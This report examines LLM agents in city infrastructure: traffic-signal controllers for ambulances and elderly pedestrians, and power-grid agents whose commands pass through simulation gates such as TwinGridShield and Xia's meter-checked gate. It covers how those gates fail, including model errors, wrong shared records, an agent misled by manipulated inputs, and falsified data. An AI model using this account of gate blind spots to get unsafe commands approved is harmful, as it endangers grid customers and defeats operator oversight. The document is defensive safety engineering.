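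The test measures the average delay of ten ambulances spread over a one-hour simulation, and the share of elderly pedestrians who finish crossing while their light is green. Elderly pedestrians walk at 0.7 metres a second, compared with 1.3 for other pedestrians. The minimum green light lasts 30 seconds, which gives an elderly person time to walk only 21 metres, and the roads have eight lanes.

The simplest language-model version gets only a description of the junction and the incident. The full version adds step-by-step instructions, a small library of past incidents, and a second call to the model that checks the answer and stores the lesson for next time. The library starts with no cases about ambulances or elderly pedestrians. These are the results in heavy traffic:

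| Version | Ambulance delay, max-pressure | Elderly crossings finished, max-pressure | Ambulance delay, predictive control | Elderly crossings finished, predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 97.6 s | 29.73% | 50.4 s | 18.92% |
| Simplest, DeepSeek-V3 | 65.1 s | 4.05% | 65.7 s | 22.97% |
| Simplest, GPT-4o | 71.5 s | 16.22% | 47.1 s | 27.70% |
| Full, first encounter, DeepSeek-V3 | 5.2 s | 84.46% | 4.2 s | 39.86% |
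| Full, first encounter, GPT-4o | 71.0 s | 97.97% | 28.0 s | 86.49% |
| Full, second encounter, DeepSeek-V3 | 0 s | 98.65% | 1.9 s | 82.88% |
| Full, second encounter, GPT-4o | 6.3 s | 98.65% | 5.4 s | 96.62% |

With max-pressure control, the simplest version cut ambulance delay by about a third or a quarter, depending on the language model, but fewer elderly people finished crossing than without a language model. Wei and colleagues simulated the two situations separately, so faster ambulances didn't cause the failed crossings. The language model adjusted the settings well for ambulances and badly for elderly pedestrians. A city that tested only ambulances would have missed the problem with crossings. Under predictive control, slightly more elderly people finished crossing, but ambulances were slower with DeepSeek-V3.

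The full version did far better, although GPT-4o's first attempt at ambulance priority under max-pressure control barely improved on the simplest version. It needed a second encounter to cut the delay from 71 seconds to 6.3. A city should therefore give the model that experience in simulation before a real patient depends on it. Even in the best crossing result, about one elderly pedestrian in 74 is still on the road when the green ends. They won't necessarily be hit, but the 3-second amber gives them time to walk only another 2 metres. Both models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Wei and colleagues leave a safety filter to future work.

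### A language model that only reads the request

In *SIGMA* (August 2026), Payra, Jagadish and colleagues give the language model a narrower job. It reads an instruction, such as a message that an ambulance is coming from the east and turning north, and converts it into 16 binary digits. Each digit stands for one combination of entry and exit roads at a four-way junction, and a 1 means that movement needs priority. If the message gives only the ambulance's entry road, the model marks every movement from that road. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, then chooses one of eight permitted phases based on the digits, the queues, the waiting times and the previous phase.

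If the language model times out or loses its connection, the system sets all 16 digits to zero and the controller carries on with ordinary traffic. The ambulance loses its priority, so conventional preemption would still be needed as a backup. The fallback also doesn't cover a wrong answer in the right format. If the model marks the south road when the ambulance is coming from the north, the controller can't detect the error. Payra and colleagues tested seven small language models on 200 emergency instructions and chose the most accurate, LLaMA-2-7B, which takes about 1.18 seconds to respond. They note that a simple rule-based program could do the same job. Since a GPS transponder can report the ambulance's approach directly, a language model is useful mainly for typed or spoken requests.

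The choice of weights also made a large difference to SIGMA's results. The controller balances five goals, including short queues, fair waiting times and emergency priority. Emergency vehicles waited an average of 23.47 seconds with tuned weights and 72.54 seconds with equal weights. The second figure is practically the same as the 72.37 seconds they waited when Payra and colleagues removed the emergency goal altogether. Including emergency vehicles in the objective therefore did not shorten their waits until the weight was high enough, as in the 133 example. Tuning the weights modestly increased the average wait for all vehicles, from 71.94 seconds with equal weights to 77.54.

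These figures come from synthetic traffic at a single junction. Payra and colleagues also simulated four real junctions in Kolkata, but they switched off the emergency function for those tests. A simpler learned controller that received the same priority digits cut the emergency wait to 29.55 seconds, so much of the benefit probably comes from knowing where the ambulance is. The wait under fixed timings was 91.15 seconds, but that test didn't include preemption. REG-TSC and Virtual Traffic Police also don't compare their systems with ordinary preemption. All three studies show that a planner can learn to favour ambulances, but none shows that it would do so better than the equipment many cities already have.

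### Which vehicles qualify

Someone also has to decide which vehicles the signals should favour. Richmond, Virginia, announced that fire engines would get preemption and buses would get priority, initially at up to 150 junctions. The city has 490 junctions with signals, according to the Richmond Free Press' *Richmond to launch smart signal system to boost bus reliability* (2025). In August, EMS1's *Va. city rolls out green-light technology for fire trucks, not ambulances* (2026) reported that ambulance officials objected, arguing that the same technology should speed up their responses to critical patients and reduce the risk of crashes.

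The disagreement predates the new system. *Plan linking city traffic lights with regional emergency vehicle system stalled* (Lazarus, 2022) reports that the head of the Richmond Ambulance Authority was already advocating preemption. Neighbouring Chesterfield and Henrico counties began making the equipment standard for both fire engines and ambulances in 2000. *Pilot program launched in Detroit to help first responders get through traffic* (CBS News, September 2026) reports that Detroit's new pilot also includes both.

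The safety argument for preemption applies to ambulances as much as to fire engines. In Vienna, Virginia, where both have transmitters, the fire chief told the Gazette Leader that crews used to go through red lights while cross traffic had a green. Preemption gives cross traffic a red light. The chief also estimated that response times on the main street had improved by 10%.

There are also reasons to limit preemption, since each request disrupts the coordination between signals and not every ambulance journey is urgent. A city can restrict preemption by the urgency of the call instead of the type of vehicle. Virginia Beach already does this with lights and sirens, which its ambulance crews may use only on selected calls. An official there told EMS1 that a rushing ambulance raises the risk of crashes in its wake, which can delay other responders.

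In Econolite's *Citywide Transit Signal Priority and Emergency Vehicle Preemption Solution* (2025), the supplier of Richmond's system describes its routing and timing as "AI-driven". Better AI wouldn't settle the dispute, because a planner can follow Richmond's rule perfectly and still hold an ambulance at a red light to let a bus through. If ambulances can't request priority, the planner will in effect give them a weight of 1, the same as a private car. The city is responsible for changing that, and could do so by equipping ambulances to request priority and having dispatchers mark urgent calls.

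## Testing a grid agent's commands in a simulation first

Suppose two parallel power lines, each rated at 80 MW, supply a town that uses 100 MW. Each line carries 50 MW. An alarm appears on one of them, and a language-model agent disconnects that line to clear the alarm. The command names a real line and has the right format, so it would pass a check of its form. All 100 MW then flows through the other line, 25% above its rating. The wires heat up and sag until they touch a tree or a protective relay disconnects the line, and the whole town loses power.

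A simulation could have predicted the overload before the switch moved. Grid-Agent, a 2025 system, tests its own plans on a simulated copy of the network. TwinGridShield, from August 2026, is a separate approval gate that simulates each command before releasing it. Researchers have tested both only on simulated networks.

### Power flow

A power flow calculation works out the voltages and line loadings for a given pattern of supply, demand and switch positions. Engineers represent the network as buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect, and branches, the lines and transformers between them. In the simplified version, called DC power flow, the flow on a line is

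f = b(θ₁ − θ₂),

where b measures how easily power passes along the line, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at its ends. The angle describes how far the alternating voltage at one point runs ahead of the voltage at another. The power entering each bus must also equal the power leaving it.

For the two identical lines, b(θ₁ − θ₂) + b(θ₁ − θ₂) = 100, so each carries 50 MW. When one line opens, only one term remains, so the angle difference doubles and the other line carries the full 100 MW. A city's network has many more equations, but software can solve them in a fraction of a second. The full version, AC power flow, also calculates voltages and losses. Its equations are nonlinear, so the software has to refine an estimate in steps and sometimes fails to find a solution.

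Language models are bad at doing this calculation themselves. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 calculate the flows on a standard 118-bus test network from the raw data. Its average error was about 99 MW per line. When the same model could call a power-flow program, the error fell to 0.0025 MW. Both systems below therefore leave the physics to conventional software.

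### Grid-Agent's sandbox

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among five agents. The topology agent reads the network data and lists any violations (voltages outside their limits, overloaded lines or buses cut off from the supply). The planner, a language model, writes a list of actions to fix them. The executor applies these actions to a sandbox, an isolated copy of the network, and runs a power-flow calculation. The validator checks whether the plan has removed the violations without causing new ones elsewhere. If the plan fails, the validator undoes the changes and requests another. Once a plan succeeds, the summarizer explains it in plain language and saves the case as training data.

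The planner can open and close switches, add and run batteries, and cut customers' demand. Its instructions are to try these actions in that order, so cutting demand is the last resort.

Zhang and colleagues tested Grid-Agent in seven scenarios on three standard networks. A 30-bus transmission network had up to five violations. A European medium-voltage network had 14 violations in one scenario and five disconnected buses in another. The hardest network, with 69 buses, had up to 29 violations or 13 disconnected buses. Grid-Agent cleared every violation in every scenario with four of the six language models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). It succeeded 63% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 44% with GPT-4.1 nano, which rarely cut demand. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the fastest, averaging under 6 seconds.

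These results are less impressive than they look. In the simulation, the planner can instantly add a battery at a bus that doesn't have one, but a utility would have to deliver and connect it. The planner succeeds if the simulated network meets its limits, so an error in the network model would not lower the score. Zhang and colleagues compare the six language models only with one another and leave conventional optimisers to future work. They call Grid-Agent an exploration rather than a production-ready system.

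GridDebugAgent, which Rojas and colleagues built on the older GPT-4o, did much worse on a different test, fully repairing 17 of 39 cases. It also proposes repairs and checks them with a power flow, but it cannot add batteries. Its success rate fell from 62% on a 14-bus network to 23% on a 57-bus one, where it often ran out of attempts. Real city networks can have thousands of buses.

### Rollback on a real grid

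Rollback is reliable in a sandbox because the software has saved the network's earlier state and can reload it. On a real grid, an operator can send the opposite command, but the grid may have changed in the meantime.

One example, which involved no AI, comes from Europe. On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz opened a high-voltage line so that a cruise ship could pass along the river Ems. Its staff assumed, without a calculation, that the grid could still withstand another failure. According to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators, another line, from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, was close to its limit half an hour later. To relieve it, the dispatchers connected two sections of a substation, expecting the current to fall by about 80 amperes. Instead it rose by 67, and a relay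 disconnected the line. More lines tripped, the European grid split into three parts and over 15 million households lost power.

The two sides of the split soon ran at different frequencies. At 22:40, E.ON Netz tried to close the line over the Ems again, but it tripped because the frequencies were about 0.3 hertz apart. At 22:46, the operator closed both of the line's circuits, and the resulting oscillations tripped two transformers and another line within about four seconds. Closing the line was the exact reverse of the command that had opened it, yet it made the damage worse. It took 38 minutes to reconnect all three parts of the grid.

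The accident is also a good argument for simulating commands. When investigators later simulated the substation change with a power flow calculation, they found the 67-ampere rise. The dispatchers were in a hurry and had not run one. A sandbox might have stopped them from making the change, but its rollback function would not have helped afterwards.

### TwinGridShield's release rule

Grid-Agent makes the check part of the agent system, while *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) puts it in a gate outside. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so every command has to go through the gate. It can use only four commands: change a generator's output, open a line or transformer, cut a share of the demand at one bus, or do nothing. It has no command to close a line, so it cannot try to reconnect one that has been opened.

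Other designs restrict the agent in similar ways. *Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026) lets a language model reach a grid simulator only through 36 defined tools, none of which operates real switches. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to propose which power lines to open during wildfire shutoffs. The model gives its proposals as a structured list, which software can check before anyone acts on it.

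A short list of commands doesn't prevent the overload in the opening example, because opening a line is on the list. TwinGridShield therefore checks each command in two stages. It first confirms that the command names real equipment and that its numbers are in range. It then applies the command to a snapshot of the network, runs a DC power flow and compares the result with a list of limits:

- The network must stay in one piece, and the calculation must have a solution.
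- The flow on every line and transformer must be within its rating.
- Every generator must be within its minimum and maximum output.
- Cuts in demand must stay within a total limit and a tighter limit for critical customers.

Let x be the present state of the network, a the proposed command, f̂(x, a) the predicted state afterwards and S the set of states that meet all these limits. The release rule is

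G(x, a) = 1[a is well formed] × 1[f̂(x, a) ∈ S],

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The gate releases the command only if G = 1. Otherwise, nothing happens to the grid, and a person or a separately certified controller receives the list of limits that the command would have broken. In the opening example, the predicted flow of 100 MW exceeds 80, so G = 0 and the line stays closed.

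Rafy proves that no released command can take the network outside S, given three assumptions. Every command must pass through the gate, the equipment must carry out only released commands, and the model must exactly predict every quantity the limits refer to. The proof is short because a released command has a predicted state inside S, and the actual state is assumed to match the prediction. Engineers can largely secure the first two assumptions through wiring and access control, but the third is never exactly true of a real grid.

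The rule can also block helpful commands when the grid is already outside S. Suppose a line rated at 80 MW is carrying 100 MW, and the agent proposes a cut in demand that would bring it down to 85 MW. The predicted state is still outside S, so the gate blocks the command and the line stays at 100 MW until somebody intervenes. Partial repairs can be valuable. GridDebugAgent fully repaired fewer than half of its cases, but it cut total violations from 497 to 237. The gate could also release commands that reduce an overload without causing or worsening another.

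A gate can also replace a bad command instead of blocking it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a gate that searches a small set of prepared actions for the safe one closest to the original command. The grid still gets a response, but the gate checks the replacement with the same simulation, so any error in the simulation affects that check too.

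### When the model doesn't match the grid

Rafy tested TwinGridShield on a standard network with 14 buses, five generators and 20 branches. A random source, rather than a language model, proposed the commands. In 500 of the 1,000 trials, this source represented an agent misled by manipulated inputs. Rafy set it to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time in those trials, and it produced 421 unsafe proposals. That count results from the setting and doesn't show how often a real agent would go wrong.

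A check of the commands' format stopped none of the 421 unsafe commands. TwinGridShield stopped all of them without blocking any safe command, and typically took less than a thousandth of a second. However, Rafy used the same model, data and limits to decide which commands were unsafe, so this result shows that the software follows its own rule, as Rafy acknowledges.

A second experiment is more informative. The gate kept its original model while Rafy changed the simulated "real" network, either by altering the demand at each bus at random or by lowering the true rating of every line and transformer. These are the shares of unsafe commands that the gate released:

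| Size of error | Demand off by up to this much | True ratings lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Random errors in demand partly cancel out, because one bus uses more than expected and another uses less, but the errors in the ratings were all in the same direction. If the gate uses a rating of 80 MW for a line that can really carry only 64 MW, every command that leaves between 64 and 80 MW on that line looks safe.

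An error of this size occurred in 2006. E.ON Netz's settings allowed up to 2,550 amperes on the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line for an hour, but the relay at the other end, owned by the neighbouring operator RWE, disconnected the line at 2,100 amperes, 18% lower. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers didn't know about the lower limit. RWE said it had supplied the settings in 2003 and mentioned them again by telephone on the evening of the disconnection. A gate that relied on E.ON Netz's figure would have had the same error.

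Rafy suggests safety margins, which would block more safe commands. To allow for a 20% error in the line ratings, the gate would have to treat every rating as 20% lower. Rafy had set the ratings of the busier lines at 135% of their normal flow, so the margin would put their limits only 8% above normal flow. In 159 of the experiment's 1,000 trials, the network already exceeded the reduced limits before any command. An operator who got alarms that often would be tempted to reduce the margin.

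Better measurements would allow a smaller margin, as long as they don't share the model's errors. Qianxue Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tests a gate that uses independent meters for this purpose.

### What a steady-state check omits

Both systems calculate the state the grid would settle into after a command. Even with perfect data, this calculation leaves out several ways a command can do harm.

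The DC version ignores voltage, because it assumes that the voltage is normal everywhere. Suppose that each of the two lines to the town were rated at 120 MW, so that one could carry the whole load. TwinGridShield would then allow the agent to open the other. But the town's motors also draw reactive power, which supports their magnetic fields and pulls the voltage down. Let V be the voltage in the town as a fraction of normal, P and Q its ordinary and reactive power, and X the reactance of the route, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. If the voltage at the supply end is normal and the lines have no losses, then

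V⁴ + (2QX − 1)V² + X²(P² + Q²) = 0.

With 100 MW as the unit, let P = 1 and Q = 0.3, and let each line have X = 0.2. Two lines in parallel have a combined X of 0.1, so the voltage is 96% of normal. With one line open, X is 0.2 and the voltage drops to 91%, below the usual lower limit of 95%. At that level, lights dim and some equipment may malfunction, although no line is overloaded.

Grid-Agent checks voltages and should catch this. *GridAnchor* (2026), a newer checking system, predicts voltages with a linear approximation to AC power flow and can adjust a command it flags. The approximation is based on a network with medium demand, so it is likely to be less accurate on the hottest and coldest days, when the grid is under the most strain.

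The grid also has to survive the first few seconds after a change. Generators across a network turn in step, and a sudden change makes them swing against each other. They can fall out of step before reaching a final state that looks safe in a power flow. According to *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026), power-flow results alone cannot establish stability after a disturbance. For example, an ordinary power flow assumes a single frequency throughout the network, so it could not have represented the two regions 0.3 hertz apart in the failed reconnections of 2006.

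Engineers have tools for this, but they take longer to run. In *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026), a language model runs up to four kinds of study to decide whether a new power plant or large customer can connect to the grid. It begins with an AC power flow and then simulates the loss of individual components. For solar farms, wind farms and batteries, it can also simulate ten seconds of grid operation, including a short circuit of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, to check that the generators stay synchronized. The last study estimates whether the local grid is strong enough to support the new equipment. A decision about a new connection can wait for these simulations, but an agent responding to an overload may have only minutes.

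A single power flow calculation also leaves out protection devices. When a relay disconnects a line, the power moves to other lines and may trip their relays as well. The calculation describes the network before any of this happens. To predict a cascade, the software would need every relay's settings and would have to repeat the calculation after each trip.

Finally, the order of a plan's actions matters. With the original 80 MW lines, an agent might plan to open one line and then cut the town's demand by 30 MW. The final flow of 70 MW is safe, but the remaining line carries 100 MW until the second command takes effect. Grid-Agent's validator checks the network only after the whole plan has run, so it could approve this. TwinGridShield checks each command separately and would block opening the line unless the cut in demand came first. However, the limits it checks don't include the N-1 rule,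 which requires a network to survive the loss of any single component. It could therefore still release a series of commands that each keep the grid within those limits but together use up the grid's spare capacity.

### The 2026 checklist

Rojas and colleagues end their 2026 tutorial with an eight-point checklist for agents that rely on conventional solvers. Two of its points, on choosing a software framework and on tasks that have no solver, hardly apply here. The other six compare with the two systems as follows:

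| Checklist point | Grid-Agent | TwinGridShield |
|---|---|---|
| Leave physical calculations to a solver | Yes | Yes |
| Give tools fixed inputs and clear error messages | Structured list of actions | Four commands with checked targets and ranges |
| List the checks that a result must pass | Voltage, overloads, disconnected buses | Overloads, disconnected buses, generator output, demand cuts |
| Stop and report the reason when a check fails | Restores the copy and tries again | Blocks the command and escalates |
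| Keep only verified results in long-term memory | Saves successful cases for training | Keeps a log but doesn't learn |
| Compare with a language model working alone | No | No language model tested |

Rojas and colleagues give Grid-Agent only partial credit on the fourth point because it has a validation step but no firm rule for stopping when validation fails. In the published algorithm, the loop also ends after a maximum number of attempts and returns the modified network even if violations remain. A utility that connected this output to real switches would need another check between them.

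The checklist mainly covers whether an operator can trust the numbers in an agent's answer. It is less complete as a guide to operating equipment because it doesn't require a margin for errors in the model, a fresh check just before a switch moves, or a safe state after every step of a plan. Elsewhere in the tutorial, Rojas and colleagues recommend putting tools that change the grid behind simulation, rule checks or human approval. They also caution that a "trusted" solver can be wrong, and list real-time control and coordinating protection devices among the problems their work leaves open.

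## When the simulation and the planner share the same wrong data

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid and a regional operator, MISO, was responsible for warning it of trouble. MISO's software for spotting danger in advance was out of action for most of the afternoon, partly because it modelled two disconnected power lines as working.

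The software was a state estimator. Operators can't measure everything on a grid, and their measurements contain errors. A state estimator combines those measurements with a model of the network to estimate the voltage at every bus and the flow on every line. Other simulations start from this state estimate. MISO used it to test what would happen if the grid lost another line or generator.

### Four hours without a reliable estimate

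MISO normally ran its estimator every five minutes. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), at about 12:15 the results stopped matching the measurements. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to investigate and found that the estimator still treated an out-of-service line as working. He corrected this and had a good result by 13:00, but he went to lunch without switching the automatic runs back on.

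At 14:02, a second line, Stuart-Atlanta in southern Ohio, touched a tree and tripped. MISO restarted the automatic runs at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again because its data showed Stuart-Atlanta in service. By 15:09 an engineer suspected that the line was out, but an operator mistakenly said it was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to get a result on that assumption. Then the operator phoned PJM, the regional grid operator responsible for the line, and they confirmed that it had tripped. The estimator worked once the record was corrected. MISO's tools were fully automatic again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

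FirstEnergy lost a large generator at 13:31. A working estimator could have shown MISO that losing a major line would now overload others, and MISO could have warned FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy lost such a line at 15:05. By 15:46 the only possible remedy was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late.

The estimator failure was only one of the blackout's causes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also blamed FirstEnergy for letting trees grow into its lines and for failing to understand how vulnerable the Cleveland-Akron area was to voltage problems. In a separate fault, FirstEnergy's own alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and its control room didn't realise this for over an hour. The loss of Stuart-Atlanta contributed to the blackout only by disabling MISO's estimator, since it had no significant electrical effect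 on FirstEnergy's grid.

Similar failures still happen. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 10 significant losses of state estimation or the simulations that depend on it in North America in 2024, up from 6 in 2023. The main cause was the modelling of neighbouring networks, as with Stuart-Atlanta. Many operators now model more of their neighbours' equipment, which helps them anticipate problems but gives them more records to keep correct. None of the 42 control-system failures reported in 2024 cut off any customers. Maintenance is another recurring cause. MRO's *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026) reports that control centres in the central region it oversees lost monitoring or control four times in 2025, each time during or shortly after routine maintenance.

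MISO's staff knew something was wrong because the estimator failed visibly. A smaller error in the records can be more dangerous, because the estimator still produces a plausible result.

### How an estimate can hide a wrong record

Suppose a meter measures the power entering one section of a feeder, the local line that supplies a neighbourhood. It reads 500 kW and is typically accurate to about 10 kW. A forecast puts the customers' demand at 560 kW, but forecasts like this are typically off by about 150 kW. The estimator chooses the demand d that minimises

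((d − 500)/10)² + ((d − 560)/150)².

The answer is about 500.3 kW, because the calculation gives the accurate meter far more weight than the rough forecast. A real estimator does the same for hundreds or thousands of quantities at once.

The software detects bad data by measuring the remaining disagreement. At 500.3 kW the formula gives a total of 0.16, which is small enough to pass. If the records wrongly place a solar system producing 100 kW in this section, the estimator calculates the meter reading as d − 100 and so puts demand at about 600 kW. That happens to be closer to the forecast, so the remaining disagreement falls to 0.07 and the wrong record passes the test more easily than the correct one.

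Large errors are easier to catch. If the records showed a switch in the wrong position and put another 1,000 kW of demand behind the meter, the gap would be too big to blame on the forecast. MISO's errors on the two lines were of this kind.

A wrong estimate that passes these tests can cause a shared-evidence failure, in which the gate approves an unsafe proposal because it relies on the same wrong data as the planner. TwinGridShield is vulnerable to this failure, and a gas utility's gate would be too if the utility's maps left out a pipe.

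Agreement between a planner and a gate is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. If each is wrong about 5% of proposals for unrelated reasons, both are wrong about only 0.25%. If the errors instead come from wrong records that both rely on, and those records affect 5% of proposals, both are wrong about the full 5%. Writing the gate's software separately doesn't prevent these shared errors if the gate still reads the same records.

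### A feeder with wrong records

In November 2026, Xia measured how often this happens on a simulated feeder with 123 buses and 26 solar systems. One model represented the real grid, which neither the planner nor the gate could access directly. A second model, built from the utility's records, served as the operator's digital twin.

In each case, the operator had restricted the output of two to five solar systems and received a request to let them produce more. Extra solar power raises the voltage along a feeder, and the upper limit was 105% of normal. Xia sized the 1,654 requests so that the actual highest voltage would fall between 104% and 106.5%, with an equal chance of a safe or an unsafe result. These cases are hard because the safe requests ended within about one percentage point of the limit.

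The ordinary gate checked for bad data, ran an AC power flow on the twin and approved the request if the predicted voltages were within the limit. With correct records it worked well, approving about 3% of unsafe requests and refusing about 3% of safe ones. Xia then introduced one type of error at a time and tested two stronger gates. One added readings from customers' smart meters, and the other added both the readings and a small trial of the change. These are the shares of unsafe requests that each gate approved:

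| Error in the records | Ordinary gate | With meter readings | With readings and a trial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system on the wrong phase | 42% | 28% | 12% |
| Line impedance too low | 24% | 12% | 10% |
| Inverter's voltage control listed as on when it was off | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator listed one step too low | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Capacitor listed as off when it was on | 0% | 0% | 0% |
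| Switches in the wrong position | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A phase here is one of the three live wires in a feeder, not a traffic signal phase. Small solar systems usually connect to one wire. If the records put a system on the wrong wire, the twin predicts a voltage rise there and misses the rise on the wire the system uses. One wrong label raised the share of unsafe approvals from about 3% to 42%.

The ordinary gate's zeros for switches and capacitors came with refusals of safe requests. When the bad-data tests caught the wrong switch positions, the gate refused every safe request, and would have kept doing so until somebody corrected the records. With the capacitor error, it refused 57% of them. Refusal is reasonable when the request is for more solar power, which can usually wait. But in Ohio in 2003, the grid needed a large cut in demand, and a gate that refused every command without a valid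 estimate would have blocked it.

Xia also tested deliberately falsified data, which led to unsafe approvals at the ordinary gate more often than any of these accidental errors did. Independent readings stopped most of those approvals.

### Measured voltage plus predicted rise

The check that uses smart meters is a single inequality:

measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ voltage limit.

Suppose the normal voltage is 240 volts, so the limit is 252. The state estimate puts the voltage at a house at 246.5 volts, and the twin predicts that the extra solar power will raise it by 3.5. The ordinary gate adds these to get 250 volts and approves the request. But the meter at the house reads 249 volts, and adding 3.5 gives 252.5. The independent check therefore refuses the request, whatever caused the estimate to be 2.5 volts too low.

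In the experiment, the gate applied this inequality at the four meters where the twin predicted the largest rises. The same readings could instead go into the state estimator as extra data, which worked better for the inverter error. When Xia adjusted both methods to refuse safe requests at a similar rate, the estimator with the extra readings approved unsafe ones 5.8 percentage points less often. The inequality is easier to audit, though, because an engineer can check each refusal by adding two numbers.

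The readings don't have to come from smart meters if the error is accidental. Xia also tried fresh voltage readings from the solar systems, which already supply data to the estimator. With the same inequality, the gate approved 29% of unsafe requests with the wrong-phase error and 14% with the impedance error, about the same as with smart meters. The solar systems were reporting their voltages correctly, so the improvement came mainly from using the measured voltage instead of the estimated one.

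Smart meter checks also rely on the utility's records of which phase each meter is on. A wrong label can affect both the twin's prediction and how the gate interprets the meter. This helps explain why the gate still let through 28% of unsafe requests when it used the readings alone and the recorded phase was wrong.

### Testing the prediction with a trial step

The inequality replaces the estimated voltage but keeps the predicted rise, which can also be wrong. For a solar system that supplies only ordinary power, the rise is roughly

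ΔV = RP/V,

where R is the resistance of the line, P the extra power and V the voltage. If the records give a resistance of 0.05 ohms, an extra 16.8 kW at 240 volts raises the voltage by 3.5 volts. If the true resistance is 60% higher, at 0.08 ohms, the rise is 5.6 volts.

Suppose the meter reads 247.5 volts. The gate predicts 251 volts and approves, but the true result would be 253.1 volts, which is over the limit. The meter is accurate, so a better one wouldn't help.

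The gate can detect this error by allowing half of the extra power and reading the meter again. For half the change, the model predicts a rise of 1.75 volts, to 249.25. The voltage actually rises by 2.8 volts, to 250.3. This is still within the limit, but the rise is 1.05 volts more than predicted, so the model is wrong and the gate should refuse the other half.

Comparing two readings from the same meter also removes any constant error. If the meter always reads 1 volt high, the difference between its readings before and after the trial is still correct. Only the random error in each reading remains. In Xia's simulation this is about 0.1%, or 0.24 volts here, so the typical error in the difference is about 0.34 volts. The unexpected 1.05 volts is about three times that, which would be hard to dismiss as chance.

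The trial itself must not push the voltage over the limit. Xia's gate tried half the change if the voltage would stay within the limit even with a true rise 1.5 times the prediction, and a quarter of the change otherwise. No trial took the voltage over the limit when the records were correct, but about one in a thousand did when the records had wrong phases.

A quarter-size trial is a much weaker test. In the example, the unexpected rise would be about 0.53 volts, only one and a half times the random error. The gate uses the small trial when the voltage is already high, so its test is weakest where a wrong prediction is most likely to let the voltage exceed the limit. Most of the unsafe wrong-phase requests that still passed the gate had been tested with a quarter-size trial.

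The trial step reduced unsafe approvals from 28% to 12% when the phase data was wrong, but only from 12% to 10% when the line impedance was wrong. The impedance error may have been harder to detect because it affected only the branch line to one of the requesting systems, whereas the error in the example affected the whole route.

A utility can use this method only for changes it can make gradually, such as raising solar output, and not for opening or closing a switch. Reading smart meters on demand also takes minutes, which is fast enough for releasing solar power in stages but may be too slow for relieving an overloaded line.

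### The price in refused requests

With correct records, the gate that used both readings and a trial refused 22% of safe requests, compared with about 3% for the ordinary gate. Meter errors caused most of these refusals. For example, if a request would bring the true voltage to 251.8 volts, a meter that reads 0.5 volts high would make the gate refuse it.

The gate with readings alone refused 56% of safe requests that ended within 0.25% of the limit, but only about 1% of those that ended between 0.75% and 1% away. A utility whose requests mostly leave more room would therefore have a refusal rate far below 22%. It could also skip the independent check for requests with plenty of room, as Xia suggests, but it would then be relying on the twin's estimate of how much room there was.

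More accurate meters would help too. Reducing their constant error from 0.5% to 0.1% cut refusals of safe requests from 36% to 9% for the gate that used readings alone. With a trial step, adding meters raised refusals from 11% with one meter to 37% with sixteen, because each meter is another chance for an error to cross the limit.

An ordinary safety margin also gave protection, but it refused more safe requests. With a 0.5% margin, the gate approved 13% of unsafe requests when the phase was wrong, about as many as the gate with readings and a trial. With the impedance error, it approved none, compared with 10% for the independent check. But it refused 51% of safe requests. A 1% margin stopped every unsafe request in both groups, but it also refused every safe one.

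Whether the independent check is worthwhile depends on how often the records are wrong. Suppose a utility receives 1,000 requests like Xia's, half of them unsafe, and 5% involve a wrong phase label. About 25 requests would be both unsafe and mislabeled. The ordinary gate would approve 10 or 11 of them, and the gate with readings and a trial would approve 3. The stronger gate would also refuse about 95 more safe requests. If 20% of the labels were wrong, it would stop about 30 extra unsafe requests, with a similar number of additional refusals of safe ones. A refused request wastes some solar power, while excessive voltage can damage customers' equipment, so the stronger gate may be worthwhile even when only 5% of labels are wrong. A utility could also spend the money for the check on correcting its labels, which would reduce both kinds of mistake.

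### Claude models as planners

Xia also had three of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide on the requests. Each model could run the state estimator and the twin, read up to 12 smart meters and try up to half of a change. It could then approve all or part of the request, refuse it or pass it to a person. Xia compared the models with a simple script that relied on the estimate and the twin.

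Across all the tests without a gate, the models read smart meters in 89% to 100% of cases, so they did not rely only on the twin. The next table shows how many of the 23 unsafe requests with a wrong phase label led to decisions that broke the voltage limit. The last column gives the share of the requested output that the models released when the request was safe and the records were correct.

| Planner | Limit broken, no set procedure | Limit broken, procedure in the prompt | Safe output released, no set procedure |
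|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting script | 13 | not tested | 100% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 1 | 73% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 4 | 76% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | 2 | 68% |

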